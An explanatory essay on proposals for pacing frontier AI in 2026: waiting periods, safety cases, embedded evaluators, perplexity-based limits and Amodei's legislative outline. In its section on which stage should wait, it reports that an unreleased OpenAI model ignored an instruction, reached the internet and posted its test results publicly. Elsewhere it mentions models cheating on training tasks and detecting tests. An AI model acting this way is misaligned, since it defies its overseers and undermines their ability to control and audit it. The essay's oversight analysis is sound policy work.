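Amodei called the 14-day rule an experiment. He proposed legislation that would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities and allow a government agency to extend the wait.

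Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026):

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

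These are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumptions that this wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

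A required waiting period would be weaker if it applied only to significant improvements. A company that improved its model by 10% five times in a row would end up with a model 61% better, perhaps without ever triggering the wait.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the 14-day rule and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Even an honest company can find this hard to decide. For example, researchers who find out why a model makes mistakes may make it both safer and more capable.

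Anna Wang has proposed a stricter rule: a developer would register each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with an auditor and test it for a set number of days before wider internal use. Registration would give an outsider a record of when the wait began, and a developer could not avoid the wait by saying that training was unfinished. The auditor would still need a way to detect unregistered checkpoints. Developers may save many checkpoints during one run, so the rule would also have to specify what happens when a new one is saved before the wait for the last one ends.

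### Which stage should wait?

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for delaying releases while research continues at full speed. It compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which can develop dangerous compounds as long as they test them before selling them. Under this approach, a company could test a product properly without giving up research progress.

Unlike drugs, AI models can leave the laboratory by themselves and help to design their successors. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private. The model found a way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Delaying public release would not have prevented this or the attack on Hugging Face.

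METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued for testing earlier in development, since employees could misuse a powerful model or thieves could steal its weights before release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and warns against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the company can use the model during the delay to build a stronger one that outsiders know even less about.

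A wait before release reduces the pressure on testers to meet the launch date, while a wait before internal use reduces the pressure from colleagues who need the model for their own work, so neither can replace the other.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would require a structured safety argument before a frontier RL run starts or continues. Two weeks earlier, Altman said that OpenAI already wrote safety cases before runs it expected to make a model significantly more capable. In posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he explained that older safety frameworks had focused on the release of finished models.

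According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety argument has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. For example, staff should fix training tasks that let a model score highly by cheating. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, so that investigators can work out what happened.

Safety cases address the shift in the burden of proof that Lund experienced before the Challenger launch. The people who want to train the model have to explain why it is safe, and others can examine their reasons. The guidelines also include an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so staff would not need a manager's approval to interrupt an expensive run.

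A good safety case can still be hard to write. Suppose one depends on five claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each claim independently. Their confidence in the whole argument should be

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%.$$

Being 99% confident in the whole argument would require about 99.8% confidence in each claim. A case based on several layers of protection can require less certainty about each layer, but only if the layers are unlikely to fail together.

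OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The evidence for these cases could also get worse as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become better at detecting when they are being tested and current methods of auditing their behaviour to become less reliable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

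OpenAI wrote in November that safety cases and its other new requirements slowed its releases. This suggests that staff take the requirements seriously, but reviewers can still approve a bad argument after a slow review.

Lifland opposes relying on safety cases to control the pace of AI for now and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Given the state of risk assessment, he expects that disputes over whether a model is safe enough will be unavoidable. An inspector could check a computing limit more objectively. A company could still make fast progress under a cap by using its computers more efficiently. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus said in a personal capacity that efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

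### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within an AI company with roughly the same access as its employees. They can examine records, talk to staff and check whether the company's safeguards work as it claims. They could also check the original launch plan and usage logs to see whether a team had respected a waiting period, which would answer part of Tech Trenches' objection.

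Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same. As first steps, Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September encouraged similar steps, but it was voluntary.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks neither company has fully delivered employee-like access. He says this is partly because even a well-meaning company wants to protect its intellectual property. Some limits are reasonable, since evaluators may see several competitors' secrets. But limits matter most if they cover the evidence behind a disputed release, as the redactions in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI could.

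Evaluators can also find a problem but have no power to stop a launch. If they need the company's permission to return, they may hesitate to criticise it publicly. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to give evaluators access. This would make evaluators less dependent on the companies, but would not end that dependence if each company could still choose its own evaluators.

The policy group ARI has proposed that developers supplement outside assessments with confidential quarterly reports to the government on how far they have automated AI research. They would have to report important changes within four business days. A regulator could then learn about a sudden acceleration while there was still time to respond, although it would need experts to interpret the reports.

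### Criteria, dissent and vetoes

A company can also protect its margin by writing down, before it knows the test results, what would stop a release. Developers already do part of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and rules for when to test. Many of the conditions are vague, which makes the policies less useful.

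Criteria written in advance prevent people from choosing a favourable interpretation afterwards. Suppose there are four defensible ways to score a test, for example by counting refusals or cheating differently. Each has a 10% chance of making a dangerous model look safe. If the team can choose a method after seeing the results, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one method clears the model is

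$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

In practice the errors would overlap, which lowers the figure. A rule chosen in advance can also be poor. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the least alarming of its three possible time horizons.

Companies can also rewrite their criteria, as Anthropic did with its promise of warning tests for ASL-4. Obsolete found that the policy's main version history on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention the change, although a linked document showing the edits did.

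There is a good case for letting companies revise their safety commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should adopt imperfect commitments early and improve them, since a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He suggests judging companies partly by how often they revise their rules and whether they resolve the questions they left open. A company could follow this advice and still protect its safety margin from a deadline by revising its criteria between models, but not after it starts testing one.

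Under OpenAI's guidelines, a member of another team also looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes an independent assessment, which the training team has to answer. At Thiokol, engineers raised strong objections, but the launch director never heard about them. A written dissent is more likely to survive a private management meeting, provided that the people making the decision read it. The review could also become routine, with a colleague raising minor objections and the training team repeating that earlier runs went well.

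Senior leaders then review the safety case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. This gives the head of safety more power over training than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has over releases, since the group only makes recommendations.

The number of vetoes matters less than who holds them. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run, the chance that at least one would do so is 87.5%. If two of them were so committed to the project that their chances were only 10% each, the total would fall to

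$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 59.5\%,$$

not much better than relying on the head of safety alone.

OpenAI tries to improve incentives by holding research leaders responsible for the safety case and including this in their performance reviews. That could help if a poor safety case counted against them as much as a late model. But the head of safety's veto would still offer little protection if the head of safety reported to someone who could lose a bonus over a late launch. NASA's technical authorities avoid this conflict by working outside a project's chain of command. An AI company's safety team could similarly report to a board committee and have a budget that product managers did not control.

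### A limit shared by competitors

All these measures can make a careful company slower than a careless rival. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply to all frontier developers.

On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the $i$th correct token a probability $p_i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

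$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A lower value means better predictions. The quantity $e^{-L}$ is the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gives to the correct token. On a private sample of OpenAI's code, its figures and one from Microsoft work out as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
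| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He did not specify the first limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, not his proposed limit.

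Developers can measure perplexity before they know which new abilities a model has, which is an advantage over test scores. But perplexity leaves out what a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

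Different companies' scores are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average 4 bytes of text and its log-perplexity is 0.80, while another's average 5 bytes and its log-perplexity is 0.90. The second company's score looks worse, but its model is better per byte:

$$\frac{0.80}{4\ln 2} \approx 0.29 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.90}{5\ln 2} \approx 0.26 \text{ bits per byte}.$$

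Companies would also need a common set of text that none of them had trained on. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because both models used the same tokens and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the private sample.

Sharing scores without agreeing on a limit could increase the pressure. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the race models, learning how capable a rival is tends to do harm, but learning that the rival has stopped tends to help. A shared limit would let companies know that their rivals had stopped, if outsiders could verify that every company was respecting it.

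On 30 November Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published a broader proposal. They called for limits on how far AI could exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI argued that shared standards would prevent careful companies from losing ground, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a company would need to pass that check.

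Microsoft supported the publication of perplexity scores, but no other developer had publicly agreed to a limit when Pachocki made his proposal. Anthropic may have had legal reasons not to publish its scores. According to Zvi, it was in a quiet period until 14 December following its share listing, and new figures could have exposed it to lawsuits for leaving them out of its prospectus.

### Amodei's five principles

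Amodei proposed legislation because a voluntary agreement cannot bind a company that refuses to join. His November outline has five main elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or outside organisations that they license would test frontier models.
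- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly employee-like access.
- **A speed limit.** Companies would wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block internal training and use as well as public releases, but only by following a defined procedure. This would go further than any American law passed by December 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

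Zvi supports most of the outline but doubts that risk assessments and tests would have enough force. He says Anthropic already has its own safety policy and a separate framework written to comply with California's law. This suggests companies could prepare a report for regulators without changing how they make decisions. An auditor who could compare the report with internal records would make this harder.

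### Who writes the rules?

Large AI companies could shape regulations to suit themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a policy framework OpenAI published in June described pre-emption of state laws by federal law in much more detail than thresholds, measurement methods or the organisations that would assess models. States could lose their powers before a working replacement existed.

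Amodei opposes broad pre-emption in his outline. Federal law would set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its negligence. This answers part of the objection, but Congress could adopt only part of the outline, and companies could lobby for the parts they liked.

Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. If audits and reports cost $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on them. Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, would spend less than 0.1%. The speed limit would instead mainly affect the leading companies, because it applies to models that advance the frontier, and it could give smaller competitors time to catch up.

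### China, and the cost of delay

An American law could also give foreign developers time to catch up. According to Observer, China has expressed concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to hold it back. Amodei's support for keeping advanced chips from China makes that concern easier to understand, though he also wants the two countries to cooperate on safety.

Amodei and Zvi both think the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If the American lead were six months, for example, a rule that delayed American developers by two months would leave four. Lifland believes making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, which would use up any plausible American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume at the slowest pace that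 did not let China win.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi asks whether he would support a pause if every country joined, which would remove the first reason. The disagreement with Lifland is mostly about whether companies can build it safely. A delay of a few months may help substantially if careful engineering can make advanced AI safe within a year or two, but it will barely matter if that takes decades.

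Delays also postpone benefits, such as new medicines. Altman accepts that pacing has a cost but argues in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that it is worth paying. Suppose AI's future benefits are worth $6 trillion a year and a rule postpones all of them by two months, at a cost of $1 trillion. If the rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, it is worthwhile when the catastrophe would cost more than

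$$\frac{\$1\text{ trillion}}{0.01} = \$100\text{ trillion},$$

which is roughly a year of the world's economic output. If it reduces the chance by only a tenth of a point, the catastrophe would have to be ten times as costly. Lifland's estimates say how long various waits would delay AI, but not how much safer the delay would make it. That depends on what companies do with the time.
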